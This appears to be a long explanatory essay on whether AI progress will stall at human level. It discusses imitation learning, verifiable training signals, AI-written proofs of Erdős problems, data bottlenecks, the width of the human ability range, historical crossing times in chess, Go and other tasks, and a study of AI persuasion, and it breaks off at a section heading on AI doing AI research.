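### Learning chess from weak players

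Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, used chess to test the effect of noise. They trained small language models on only the moves and results of games from the website Lichess, without giving them the rules or showing them a board. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from those up to 1300, and a third from those up to 1500. To rate the models, they had them play the chess program Stockfish at three of its levels.

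The models that learned from players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The model that learned from players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

The improvement depended on two conditions, one of which was low temperature, a setting that makes a model choose its most probable move almost every time. At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move about as often as its teachers would, blunders included. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in an idealized version of this setup, the model can't beat the best of its teachers. At a temperature near zero, it in effect takes a vote among those teachers. If 60 percent of weak players would find the winning move and the rest would blunder in various ways, the model plays the winning move nearly every time. Most of the benefit came from a few positions where this made a large difference.

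The other condition was variety in the training games. Strong players' moves are more alike than weak players' moves, so a vote among strong players removes fewer errors. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that random mistakes don't explain the gap between 1500 and 2000 players. This would explain why the third model failed to improve on its teachers.

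The experiment shows that an imitator can surpass everyone it imitates, but not that it can surpass the best humans, since a player rated 1500 is an ordinary amateur. According to the paper, removing errors is no evidence that a model could find solutions that a human expert could not.

In later work, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested other mechanisms by training models on text that simulated experts wrote about fictional people and places. When each of 100 experts had only 20 percent of the facts right but erred at random, the model got over 80 percent right, because the true answer was still the most common one. When the experts specialized and wrote mainly about what they knew, the model became almost perfectly accurate, provided there were enough of them.

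Combining knowledge from different experts was harder. If one expert knows which country a woman was born in and another knows that country's capital, naming the capital of her native country requires both facts. The model answered 34 percent of such questions correctly, compared with 20 percent for a simple shortcut, and over 60 percent when it could write out the intermediate step. It answered questions that none of the experts could, but only by combining what they already knew. Abreu and colleagues note that their framework doesn't cover the discovery of new skills.

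### Predicting text and writing it

Predicting what someone will write often takes more ability than writing it, but the argument for an imitation ceiling assumes that it doesn't. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of Tycho Brahe, who recorded the positions of the planets in the late 1500s. Brahe only had to look to write down where Mars was, but an AI that had to predict his next entry would have to know how Mars moves, which Brahe never worked out. So training the AI to predict Brahe more accurately would reward it for knowing more astronomy than he did.

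Even if people typed every word of the training text, the objective of predicting it has no maximum at human ability, because predicting text can be harder than writing it. A scientist reports a measurement by reading it off an instrument, while a model has to anticipate the result. A mathematician may spend a month on a proof and publish only the finished version, which the model has to predict one word at a time without the month's notes. If the training text includes games between chess programs, predicting the moves perfectly requires playing as well as the programs do.

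It doesn't follow that real models reach that level. Brahe's journal might be too short for any practical training method to extract the laws of planetary motion from it. The page on Brahe concedes that language models trained on orbits had failed to apply Newtonian mechanics. Even if a model had learned how Venus moves, Cunningham points out, it might still answer as a person would when asked where Venus would be in June. It might reveal its better knowledge only when asked to complete the sentence "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be". Prediction could therefore teach a model more than people know while its ordinary answers remained at human level.

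### Learning from answers that a computer can check

AI developers no longer rely on prediction alone. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a checker marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the successful attempts. The checker might run a program the model wrote to see if it works, or compare the model's number with the known answer. A person may have written the problem, but nobody has to show the model how to solve it.

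A model that solves a hard problem once in a thousand tries on average has a 63 percent chance of solving it at least once in a thousand tries, and training can then make that success more common. The successful method may be one that no human has used. The self-play that trained AlphaGo Zero worked this way, and Cunningham does not count it as imitation, because the program learns from whether it won.

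Checking answers gives a model information that voting on them can't. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) gave three models 150 competition math questions and took a majority vote over 16 responses to each. When the majority was wrong, the right answer was often not among the 16. Letting the same model reason further rarely changed the result, but running programs corrected more errors than it introduced. The experiment tested question answering rather than training, but the same limit applies to a model that tries to learn from its own judgments.

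Reinforcement learning also has limits. A model that would succeed only once in a trillion tries will never get a success to learn from, so developers have to start it on easier problems. They also need a checker that is cheap to run, fast and hard to fool.

### Open problems in mathematics

If AI could only reproduce what is in its training text, it couldn't solve a problem that nobody had solved. Claims that AI has solved such a problem need care. SiliconANGLE (2026) recalled that in October 2025 an OpenAI vice president credited GPT-5 with solving ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had found solutions that were already in print.

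In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI published a more careful test, described in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Epoch AI asked Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who keeps a catalog of Erdős's problems, to choose the most significant and difficult of the 652 that were still open, and he chose 68. A model had to settle each one with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. It had one attempt per problem, $300 to spend on computing, and 72 hours of working time.

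GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and four other models solved none. One solution was a counterexample that took 15 hours, and the other was a proof that took 16. Epoch got solutions to three more problems in further attempts with larger budgets and different setups. All the attempts cost over $220,000 in total.

The low score partly reflects the requirement to write proofs in Lean, which can take far more work than solving the problem. For an earlier Erdős problem, an OpenAI model wrote an 18-page proof, and the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines. But the two official solutions refute the strictest form of the imitation ceiling, because nobody knew of a solution to any of these problems in August 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that no model in the test had a published training cutoff later than that June.

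On October 6 OpenAI released a much larger set of results, 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 groups of problems. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had posed roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

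Some of the manuscripts had errors. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported the first withdrawals within 24 hours. A sign error had ruined an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more. A company representative told Retraction Watch that OpenAI had released about half of the results without fully verifying them, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. The manuscripts were still under independent scrutiny in mid-October, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

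Many of the results came with Lean proofs, and those results deserve much more confidence than the rest. By October 29, Epoch listed 17 of its 68 problems as solved, by people or by AI. It said OpenAI's release had solved many of them at once. Even with a Lean proof, mathematicians have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and decide whether the result matters.

A good mathematician might have solved some of these problems with a year of uninterrupted work, so the results are stronger evidence that AI can go beyond its training text than that it can go beyond what humans can do. Ruthenis's objection that a model might only be combining distant ideas still applies, but human mathematicians often do the same, and their results count as discoveries.

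Mathematics is also an unusually favorable case. A computer can check a proof with far less work than it takes to find one, and the check is just as reliable when no person understands the proof. Failed attempts do no harm. An AI can make thousands of attempts without waiting for an experiment, and a good statement of the problem contains everything the AI needs. Very little other work has all these advantages. The results in mathematics justify concluding that human data no longer limits AI on problems with a good checker, but extending that conclusion to other work requires further evidence.

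### Human judges

When no automatic check exists, developers often ask people to judge. Raters compare two answers, a separate model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and developers train the AI to produce answers that this model rates highly. An AI trained this way can surpass its judges, because recognizing good work is often easier than producing it. Cunningham cites an experiment in which raters preferred AI summaries of text to human ones 70 percent of the time, though he adds that the writers of the human summaries may not have been aiming for what the raters wanted.

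People's ability to recognize good work has limits too. A chess beginner can see who won a game but can't tell which of two grandmasters' moves was better. If every judge is in the beginner's position, the AI gets no reward for choosing the better move, and may get one for choosing the move that looks better.

Having many judges helps only if they tend to be right. Suppose 101 judges compare a correct answer with an incorrect one, and each independently prefers the correct one 60 percent of the time. The majority picks the correct answer about 98 percent of the time. But if the incorrect answer sounds more confident, and each judge prefers the correct one only 40 percent of the time, the majority picks the correct answer about 2 percent of the time. Adding judges would then make it more likely that the AI is trained to give the incorrect answer.

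Human judgment is therefore a more convincing common cause than human text. It ties AI's limit to human ability because smarter judges would recognize better work. But the limit could still be above the human range, since people can recognize some work that is better than anyone's. They can also consult experts, take more time, or ask another AI to point out mistakes. How far this raises the limit depends on the task. Judges can demand calculations for a bridge design and test a scale model, but they may have little to go on when judging a plan for avoiding a war except how persuasive it sounds.

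### When human data runs out

*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by the research group Forethought, examines what happens when AI needs better data than people can supply. It calls the best data that developers can easily get from people the "human-quality ceiling". An expert's recording of how she designs an experiment would be close to this ceiling, as would an exercise in which an AI has to rebuild a complicated program that people wrote.

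Developers have improved their data largely by bringing it closer to this ceiling. They filter out bad text and pay experts to demonstrate their work. OpenAI has reportedly hired former investment bankers to build financial models for its AI to learn from. These methods draw on skill that already exists in people or in things they have made. Above the ceiling there is no such skill to draw on, so AI has to produce data better than any it has seen. It might think for a long time about a problem and then train a new version to reach the same answer quickly, or construct exercises harder than any real task.

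Forethought expects this to slow progress but not stop it, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it. For example, anyone with a computer can multiply two large prime numbers and ask for the factors of the result. They already know the answer, but a solver might need an enormous amount of computing to find it. Forethought also points out that reinforcement learning already produces data above the human-quality ceiling. In some areas the data has been close to that ceiling for a while, and if progress there has not slowed, reaching the ceiling probably has little effect.

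The analysis covers three other possible bottlenecks:

- **New techniques.** AI understands today's methods of AI research partly because people have written millions of pages about them. When AI invents a new method, no such pages exist, and it may be worse at using the new method than the old one. Forethought calls this the "paradigm tax" and thinks AI can pay it by generating many examples or by learning from fewer.
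- **Quantity of data.** AI has improved on rapidly growing amounts of data, which can't continue forever. Forethought replies that better software consists partly in getting the same ability from less data, and that researchers can use the same data in many experiments.
- **Ordinary jobs.** An AI that excels at research might know little about running a factory. Forethought expects later AI to learn from about as few examples as people do. If a thousand people in each job recorded their work for four months, that would provide some 300 years of experience.

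Forethought accepts that a lack of data might significantly delay the point at which AI can match human AI researchers, particularly if practice on one kind of task continues to help little with others. But it thinks data problems after that point are unlikely to more than double the time that rapid progress takes.

The claim that progress will keep accelerating depends on the lack of good human data slowing every stage by about the same factor. Suppose that three successive improvements would take 12, 8 and 5⅓ months if good human data were always available. If its absence makes each take 1.5 times as long, they take 18, 12 and 8 months, and progress still speeds up. But if the factor grows by half at each stage, from 1.5 to 2.25 to 3.375, all three take 18 months. The factor would have to grow faster still to halt progress.

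There is some reason to expect a constant handicap in mathematics, because a proof checker works equally well at every level. Where people have to do the checking, the handicap probably grows as AI's work gets further beyond them.

### Work that nobody can check quickly

An AI can write a thousand plans for reforming a city's schools in an afternoon, but finding out whether pupils do better may take 15 years, and by then much else will have changed. The problem is easy to set, as Forethought says, but the answer is hard to check. So is the answer to which business strategy to choose, or which scientific question is worth spending a career on.

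Thinking for longer is only a partial solution. If the AI can catch its own errors on reflection, training on its considered answers will improve it. But if it has a mistaken theory of how children learn, reflection may produce many careful plans that all depend on that theory. This is the problem of shared errors again, because all the plans come from the same AI.

The AI might instead get better at such work by practicing on problems that it can check. Someone who learns to reason carefully in mathematics may reason somewhat better about schools. But Forethought itself observes that reinforcement learning still seems to bring fairly limited benefits outside the tasks used in training. If that remains true, AI could far surpass people in mathematics and programming while staying near their level in work that depends on judgment. A forecaster could then reasonably give a common cause a low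 probability for the first kind of work and a much higher one for the second.

But slow feedback affects people too. An executive might make 20 major decisions in a career and learn the results of half of them. An AI that advised 10,000 companies, each making one such decision a year, could see thousands of results annually. However, current AI systems usually need many more examples than a person does to learn well. Depending on how these factors balance, AI limited by slow feedback could end up well below the best executives or far above them, so the shortage of results is no particular reason to expect AI to stop at human level.

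Human judges hold AI near human level, but only while their opinion is the main feedback it gets. This limit would be permanent only if developers kept training AI to satisfy judges even after companies and governments had decades of results from following its advice.

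## How wide the human range is and how long AI takes to cross it

If AI far surpassed people in mathematics but its judgment about school reform stayed close to theirs, it would have neither stopped at human level nor passed it. Some critics expect AI to normally be uneven in this way, because they think intelligence has no single scale on which "human level" could be a point.

### Many skills instead of one scale

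Kevin Kelly's 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium, raises this objection. He describes intelligence as a mixture of many kinds of thinking, each with its own scale, and concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla from least to most intelligent. A squirrel remembers where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is dim in most other ways. Kelly expects AI to exceed people in many dimensions, but doesn't expect any one system to be better at everything. He points out that after 200 years of industry, no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

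He also gives an engineering reason, which is that every design involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything can't do each thing as well as a specialized one. That holds when both have the same resources. But a modern smartphone, which is a compromise in every respect, outperforms a digital camera, a pocket calculator and an electronic organizer from 1995 at the tasks they were built for. A general AI could likewise be worse than specialized AI at most things and still be better than people at all of them.

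Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, supposes for the sake of argument that intelligence can be measured and compared. Even so, he describes human intelligence as a probability distribution rather than a point, and asks whether AI would have to exceed the average person or the smartest human ever before anything special happened. He sees no reason why passing humans should be a tipping point, since Copernicus and Darwin taught us that we are less special than we would like to believe. The coincidence argument relies on the same thought, which implies that human level is no more a natural place for AI to speed up than to stop.

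The coincidence argument still works when applied to each skill separately, but its conclusion changes. Suppose AI reaches the human range on a hundred skills, and each has the toy model's 8 percent chance of ending there. If the end points are independent, about 8 of the skills end inside the human range and about 92 above it. The chance that all hundred end inside it is practically zero, and the chance that none do is $0.92^{100}$, or about 1 in 4,000. So the argument counts heavily against a general plateau at human level, and also against the idea that AI will eventually surpass people at everything.

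This matters because most work needs several skills. If a job needs ten, the chance that at least one ends inside the human range is $1 - 0.92^{10}$, or about 57 percent. Often that would do little harm. A doctor with ordinary manners and an extraordinary knowledge of medicine is still better than most. But some work, such as drafting a contract, is only as good as its worst part. AI's results in such work could stay at human level because one skill out of ten happened to end there, which wouldn't be much of a coincidence. Giving that part of the job to a person or to a program built for it would avoid the problem, but that isn't always possible.

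### Are all human brains nearly alike?

A wider human range makes AI more likely to stop inside it, as in the toy model, and means AI must improve more to get past it.

Many people who expect superintelligence have thought that the range of human intelligence is very narrow. All human brains have nearly the same design, and Einstein's brain differed far less from a village idiot's than either does from a mouse's. On this view, AI that has taken decades to reach the bottom of the range should cross it very quickly. Scott Alexander's blog post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017) illustrates this with a hypothetical timeline in which AI reaches the level of a chimpanzee in 2030, an ordinary person on January 1, 2040, and Einstein on January 2.

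Katja Grace of AI Impacts thinks this reasoning is wrong. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), she imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some can go hundreds of miles per hour and others barely crawl. A man building his own car sees how similar they are and concludes that once his car reaches two miles per hour, it will soon be fast. He has overlooked that the slow rocket cars have broken fuel tanks. Someone can fix a slow rocket car in an afternoon because it already contains nearly all the design work for a fast one, while his own car might need two more centuries of design.

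Slow people may be like the broken rocket cars, in that their brains have the same design as Einstein's but something went wrong in the execution. If so, the similarity of human brains doesn't show how much work it takes to get from a poor artificial mind to a brilliant one. Grace adds that a dead person's brain can also closely resemble a living person's. AI became more capable than dead people long ago, and this was no sign that it would soon surpass living ones.

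Grace also gives a reason to expect large differences between people, however hard it is to improve on a brain. New harmful mutations appear in every generation, and natural selection gradually removes them. Suppose each child has one new mutation that slightly harms the brain, and selection removes 1 percent of all such mutations per generation. The number per person then settles at about 100, where the two effects balance. The number varies by chance, so most people have between 80 and 120, and those with 80 tend to think better than those with 120. These numbers are invented, but the calculation doesn't depend on how hard it is to *design* a better brain, so we can't infer that difficulty from the spread. She allows that the spread would be informative if the harm done by one mutation tended to match the difficulty of designing a slightly smarter human.

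One reader objected that dead brains lack the electrical activity that matters most. Grace agreed, and said her point was that brains can look alike but differ in what matters. The same reader asked whether computers might also quickly become better copies of one design. She replied that the best AI at any given time is by definition the best that anyone has designed, and that it would be strange to have a good design but only broken examples of it.

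The reader may have been closer to the truth here. Walsh observed that advances at the time in deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, had come largely from bigger networks and more data. A network that is too small or trained on too little data performs much worse than the same design would at full size. Its developers can improve it by spending money, without any new idea. That takes much longer than an afternoon, but probably less than two centuries.

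Grace's argument removes a reason to expect a fast crossing but doesn't give a reason to expect a slow one. AI Impacts bases its claim that the range is wide on differences in what people achieve. According to a 1957 study, the top researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive ones. The fastest runners cover a mile about four times as fast as mediocre runners.

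But a wide range of results doesn't require a wide range of ability. If finishing a scientific paper takes eight steps, and one scientist is a third better than another at each, the advantages multiply to nearly tenfold ($1.33^8 \approx 9.8$). People are close together on some other measures. Most adults can repeat a list of four or five digits backwards, and very few can manage ten.

### Alexander's explanations

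Alexander believed the narrow-range argument until he saw AI Impacts' evidence that programs took decades to get from the level of weak human players to that of the best. He then considered several ways to reconcile the argument with the evidence.

He thought harmful mutations could explain why people differ, but they didn't explain why the distance from an ordinary person to Einstein should be large *compared with* the distance from a mouse to an ordinary person.

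Alexander next suggested that people may use very little of their brain's power on tasks like chess. Suppose a girl's $5,000 gaming computer is locked so that it runs only Minecraft, a game about building things from blocks. She can build a calculator out of blocks, but it will manage only a couple of operations per second, however powerful the computer is. A bad chess player may run chess on his brain in a similarly roundabout way, while a master uses the brain's own machinery for recognizing patterns. If so, the bottom of the human range in chess would be extremely low, and AI would need a long time to get from there to the top. Alexander objected to his own suggestion with the example of driving. Brains evolved to recognize objects and coordinate movement, so people should all be using their full power when they drive, yet in 2017 self-driving cars seemed to him to have stalled somewhere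 between the worst and the best human drivers.

He also considered averages of separate abilities. A self-driving car had faster reflexes than any person and never got lost, but it coped badly with ice or with animals running onto the road. Its overall performance could fall within the human range even if none of its separate abilities did. Alexander was sure that this happens, but he was surprised that the average of superhuman and subhuman abilities fell within the human range so often. One of his readers gave a good explanation, that people compare themselves with computers only where both have a chance of winning. Nobody organizes a contest in compiling spreadsheets, which the computer would win at once, or in charming voters, which it would have lost.

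Alexander thought the best explanation of the data was that humans are enormously far beyond other animals. Suppose mice score 10 on a "Zoological IQ" test, chimpanzees 20, the village idiot 50, an ordinary person 100 and Einstein 200. The village idiot is still much smarter than a chimpanzee, but the human range covers three quarters of the scale from zero to Einstein. If AI starts at zero and gains four points a year, it passes chimpanzees after 5 years and the village idiot after about 12, and reaches Einstein after 50.

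Alexander looked for support in a measure that compares brain size with body size, on which mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. The result depends on whether one compares the scores by ratio or by difference, and there is no biological reason to prefer one method. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is bigger than the step from chimpanzee to human by ratio (fivefold against threefold) but smaller by difference (2 points against 5). The choice of scale caused the same problem for the probability of a human-level stop.

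His explanation is also disturbing, because if evolution took humans so far beyond chimpanzees in so short a time, intelligence must be easy to increase once the basic design exists. He compared intelligence to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but easy to make bigger by adding hydrogen. Even if AI took decades to cross the human range, it might still have a lot of room to improve afterward.

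### Generating thoughts and assessing them

Language models went from writing barely coherent paragraphs to passing professional exams in a few years, which looks more like a rapid crossing of the human range than one that takes decades. Harth (2025), in *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3*, explains this by splitting intelligence into two components. The *thought generator* unconsciously produces the ideas that pop into a person's head. The *thought assessor* evaluates ideas deliberately, as when someone mulls over an idea and gradually sees that it is worse than it seemed.

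In Harth's view, language models have only the generator. They are like a smart and very knowledgeable person who says the first thing that comes to mind. Their generator went from below human level to above it within a few years, so the narrow-range argument was roughly right about that component. But improving only one of two components brings diminishing overall gains, so getting from village idiot to Einstein still takes a long time.

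An assessor matters most when each step of an argument depends on the one before. If a system gets each step right 95 percent of the time and never checks its work, it completes 4 steps without error 81 percent of the time, but 100 steps only 0.6 percent. If it catches and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, its reliability per step rises to 99.5 percent, and it completes 100 steps about 61 percent of the time. So a modest ability to check its own work can make a system useful for long tasks when it would otherwise be useless.

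Harth tested models on a small logic puzzle about a row of seven cards. In April 2023, GPT-4 guessed the answer. After an update that June, it wrote out a chain of reasoning, which was usually wrong. By early 2025, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek was checking its conclusions and starting again when they failed, though it also submitted a wrong answer. Harth guessed that the best models could then do about four steps in a row, and expected that AGI was more than ten years away, perhaps fifteen. He admitted that he had made up the numbers on his scale.

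His readers mostly criticized the forecast. One estimated that AI could do mathematics tasks that take a human about 30 minutes, and that this length was doubling every six months. At that rate, AI would reach 64-hour tasks after seven doublings, or three and a half years. Others asked why companies with billions of dollars would need a decade to build an assessor once they knew they lacked one. Harth replied that the brain has a lot of specialized machinery for assessment, though he didn't try to prove this. He added that if long reasoning was really a single trick, this would probably become clear in two or three years.

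The figure of four steps came to look far too low in less time than that, since models have now spent many hours on a single proof of an open problem. But Harth had put mathematics in the easiest of his categories. He expected the most trouble where a reasoner has to form new concepts and seldom learns whether they were any good. His account and the argument about checkable answers now both imply that AI will spend longest in the human range where feedback is rare.

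### How long AI took at six tasks

AI Impacts has tried to date when AI entered and left the human range on a few tasks. The dates depend on some debatable choices.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the crossing from 1957, when the first complete chess program apparently played at about 800 Elo, a beginner's rating, to 2006, when the program Rybka was rated 2902 and the best human, Kasparov, 2851. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* instead uses 1997 as the end date, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov, but one match doesn't show which player is stronger overall. The ratings are imperfect evidence too, because the programs earned theirs by playing each other rather than people, and a lead of 51 points is small. With either end date, the crossing took at least 40 years.

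*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) finds that programs were better than human beginners by 1987 and reached the top in 2017, when AlphaGo beat the world's highest-ranked player. For checkers (draughts in Britain), AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* dates the crossing from 1956, when IBM showed a program on television, to 1994, when Chinook drew six games with the champion, Marion Tinsley, before illness forced him to withdraw. Chinook was therefore probably close to Tinsley's level rather than clearly above it.

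The video game StarCraft came out in 1998, and programmers could apparently write a bot that beat new players from the start. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, dates the end of the crossing to 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a strong professional at the game's sequel. That professional ranked about 13th in the year's championship circuit, so AI hadn't yet beaten the best. Scientific American reported that critics called the matches unfair, and Korzekwa notes that AlphaStar compares less well with humans if it isn't allowed to give commands faster than they can.

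AI crossed the human range much faster in recognizing objects in photographs. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) covers a test that allows five guesses at what a picture shows. Five untrained people got between 74 and 89 percent right, with a median of 81. The best program passed that median in 2012 with about 85 percent, and in 2015 another made slightly fewer errors than the better of two people who had practiced the task. The "best human" benchmark therefore comes from only two people, on a task that hardly anyone does for a living or for fun.

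The last case comes from medicine. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, Johnson traces programs that look for damage from diabetes in pictures of the eye. Doctors judge such a test by its sensitivity, the share of sick patients it catches, and its specificity, the share of healthy ones it clears. Eye doctors averaged 82 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity. A program from 1996 scored 88 and 84 percent, and Google's 2016 program scored 97.5 and 93.4 percent.

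| Task | AI at the level of weak humans | AI at or near the level of the best | Years | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 | AI Impacts |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 | Grace |
| Checkers | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 | AI Impacts |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 (a strong professional) | 20 | Korzekwa |
| Naming objects in photographs | 2012 | 2015 | 3 | AI Impacts |
| Detecting eye damage from diabetes | 1996 (already close to experts) | 2016 | 20 | Johnson |

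Johnson puts the time for the eye test at about ten years, though 1996 and 2016 are twenty years apart. The case also shows Kelly's point on a small scale, since there was no one moment when AI reached human level even at this narrow task. The 1996 program was already better than the average eye doctor at catching the disease but worse at clearing healthy people. Over the next two decades, other programs gained on one measure and lost on the other. One from 2013 caught 97 percent of the sick but cleared only 59 percent of the healthy.

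In five of the six cases, AI spent at least twenty years in or near the human range but didn't stop there. By 1985, chess programs had played within that range for 28 years. An observer could reasonably have expected them to stay there for a while, but would have been wrong to infer a ceiling. By 2020 the best program had a rating of 3558, about 700 points above any human. Checkers programs did reach a ceiling, but that ceiling was perfect play, which is above the human range.

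AI can also spend years in the human range and then leave it quickly, with little warning. Alexander notes that in 1997 the best Go program needed an enormous handicap to beat an 11-year-old. As late as September 2015, no program had ever beaten a professional in a fair game, but in March 2016 AlphaGo beat one of the greatest players in the world.

Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*, argues that if narrow skills take decades, a general AI that combines many of them will probably not cross much faster. But she mentions a way in which it might. Chess programs of the time gained only 30 to 60 Elo points from each doubling of computing power. The whole range from beginner to champion is about 2,000 points, so at 60 points per doubling and eighteen months per doubling, hardware alone would take

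$$\frac{2000}{60} \times 1.5 = 50 \text{ years}$$

to cross it, which is close to what happened. (The match is partly luck, since programmers improved the software as well.) Human brains may get much more out of extra size. People with bigger brains are on average slightly more intelligent, and from that correlation Grace very roughly estimates that doubling a brain would be worth 300 Elo points. An AI that improved at that rate would cross the range in ten years. The estimate stretches a weak correlation far beyond any brain that anyone has measured, and Grace treats the question as open.

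### Two recent crossings

Since then AI has crossed some ranges much faster. In each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, the solver works out a rule from a few examples of one colored grid turning into another, then applies it to a new grid. Human testers averaged 60 percent. The best AI score rose from 3.0 percent in May 2025 to 84.6 percent nine months later, in February 2026, and reached 92.5 percent in July 2026.

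This doesn't show that AI passed the best humans, because the average doesn't measure how well the best people do. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved, so a group of people pooling their answers could score 100 percent. Developers also knew about the test and had a strong incentive to do well on it. But chess developers had at least as strong an incentive, and it took them 40 years or more.

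AI should do best on puzzles like these, which have one right answer, but in persuasion nobody can look up the right thing to say. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people in four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. In the first two, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position on British policy, discussed it by text with a human or an AI trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something nonpolitical.

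| Human persuaders | Points by which they raised agreement | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best performers from a tournament among 1,154 such workers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours of paid time on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In their coaching, they practiced against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have said at any point in their own past conversations. Even so, the best of all the human persuaders managed an estimated 9.9 points, 4 fewer than the AI. On this measure, AI was almost as far above the best person as the best person was above the average online worker. In the last experiment, persuaders tried to get people to donate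 real money to Save the Children, and AI raised more than three times as much as professional canvassers.

Hackenburg and colleagues also found that most of the AI's advantage came from speed and length. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its clear lead over the coached debaters, some of the best in the world, fell to zero. Whether AI has passed people at persuasion therefore depends on whether those limits apply, as with the limits in StarCraft. Someone receiving the messages has no reason to care about the distinction, but it matters for judging whether AI reasons better than people or only faster.

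The result covers text, not speech, where a person's voice and presence might matter more. The study weakens the idea that AI surpasses people only where a computer can check the answer, because persuasion has no such answer. But the researchers could still measure success within minutes by asking people what they thought, so the study is weaker evidence about work like school reform, where nobody learns the result for years.

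### Skills where AI has lagged

Driving is a possible example of a skill that has stayed inside the human range. If Alexander was right, self-driving cars in 2017 were better than a drunk or untrained driver and worse than a competent adult. In 2026 LeCun still complained that no car drives itself in all conditions. By that demanding standard, self-driving cars have gone at least nine years without passing good human drivers. A looser standard would count a car that handles only certain streets in good weather, and such a car might already be safer there than most people are.

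AI has done worse at handling objects. AI Impacts placed robots in the "fumbling and slow" part of the human range on some tasks. It also cited the roboticist Aaron Dollar's estimate that twenty years of work had closed less than one percent of the gap to human grasping ability. This assessment is old and robots have improved since, but at the time their progress looked much more like a stall near or below the bottom of the human range than a plateau at the level of capable people.

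Neither case is much evidence for a plateau. Nine years is short compared with the 49 that chess took, and the eye test shows that AI can stay just below expert level for two decades and then pass it. The obstacles in driving and grasping also seem to have little to do with human ability. Practice in the physical world is slow and mistakes are expensive, which could hold AI back at any level of ability.

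### What crossing times can't show

The tasks in the table are not a fair sample. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project, started from a prompt by AI Impacts to study "intellectual skills where machines have surpassed humans". Such a list can't include a skill on which AI has plateaued in the human range. It will also tend to leave out slow crossings, because computers have existed for about 80 years and a crossing that takes 150 can't have finished yet. AI Impacts' *Range of human performance*, an index of these studies, links to only five tasks, three of them board games. The table therefore shows that AI can spend decades in the human range and then leave it, but not how often AI gets stuck there.

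Some tests also have a maximum score, which can make steady progress look like a plateau. *Performance Trends in AI* (2017) first claimed that progress in image recognition was slowing down, then withdrew the claim for this reason. On ImageNet, the best program got 71.8 percent right in 2010, 84.7 percent in 2012 and 95.5 percent in 2015. The gain fell from about 6.5 points a year to 3.6, which looks like a marked slowdown. But the error rate fell by about a quarter each year in the first period and about a third each year in the second, so by that measure progress sped up. And if the best people already get 98 percent right on a test, AI can't score much higher, however capable it becomes.

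Differences in training complicate the comparison with general intelligence. A reader of Grace's pointed out that a chess champion is smarter than a beginner and has also practiced for years. If practice accounts for most of the 2,000 points between them, AI's 49 years in chess were the time it took to match a lifetime of training at one game. The range of general ability among people with equal training could be much narrower, and AI might cross it quickly. This is a serious gap in the case for slow crossings, and AI Impacts expects that general intelligence may behave differently for this reason.

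An AI can also surpass people at parts of a job without surpassing them at the whole job. It might outdo a good manager at reading contracts, forecasting sales and writing persuasive letters, each of which someone can score in an afternoon. But running the company also requires noticing which of these tasks to do next, a skill for which nobody has a rating.

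## Whether progress speeds up, slows down or is halted once AI reaches human level

AI research takes many skills, and AI's progress through the human range may matter more there than in any other area. People still direct most of the work of improving AI. If AI could do all of that work as well as they do, a company could add researchers by running more copies of a program, and progress might speed up sharply. Reaching human level would then affect the pace of progress even if it didn't limit how far AI gets.

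### AI that does AI research

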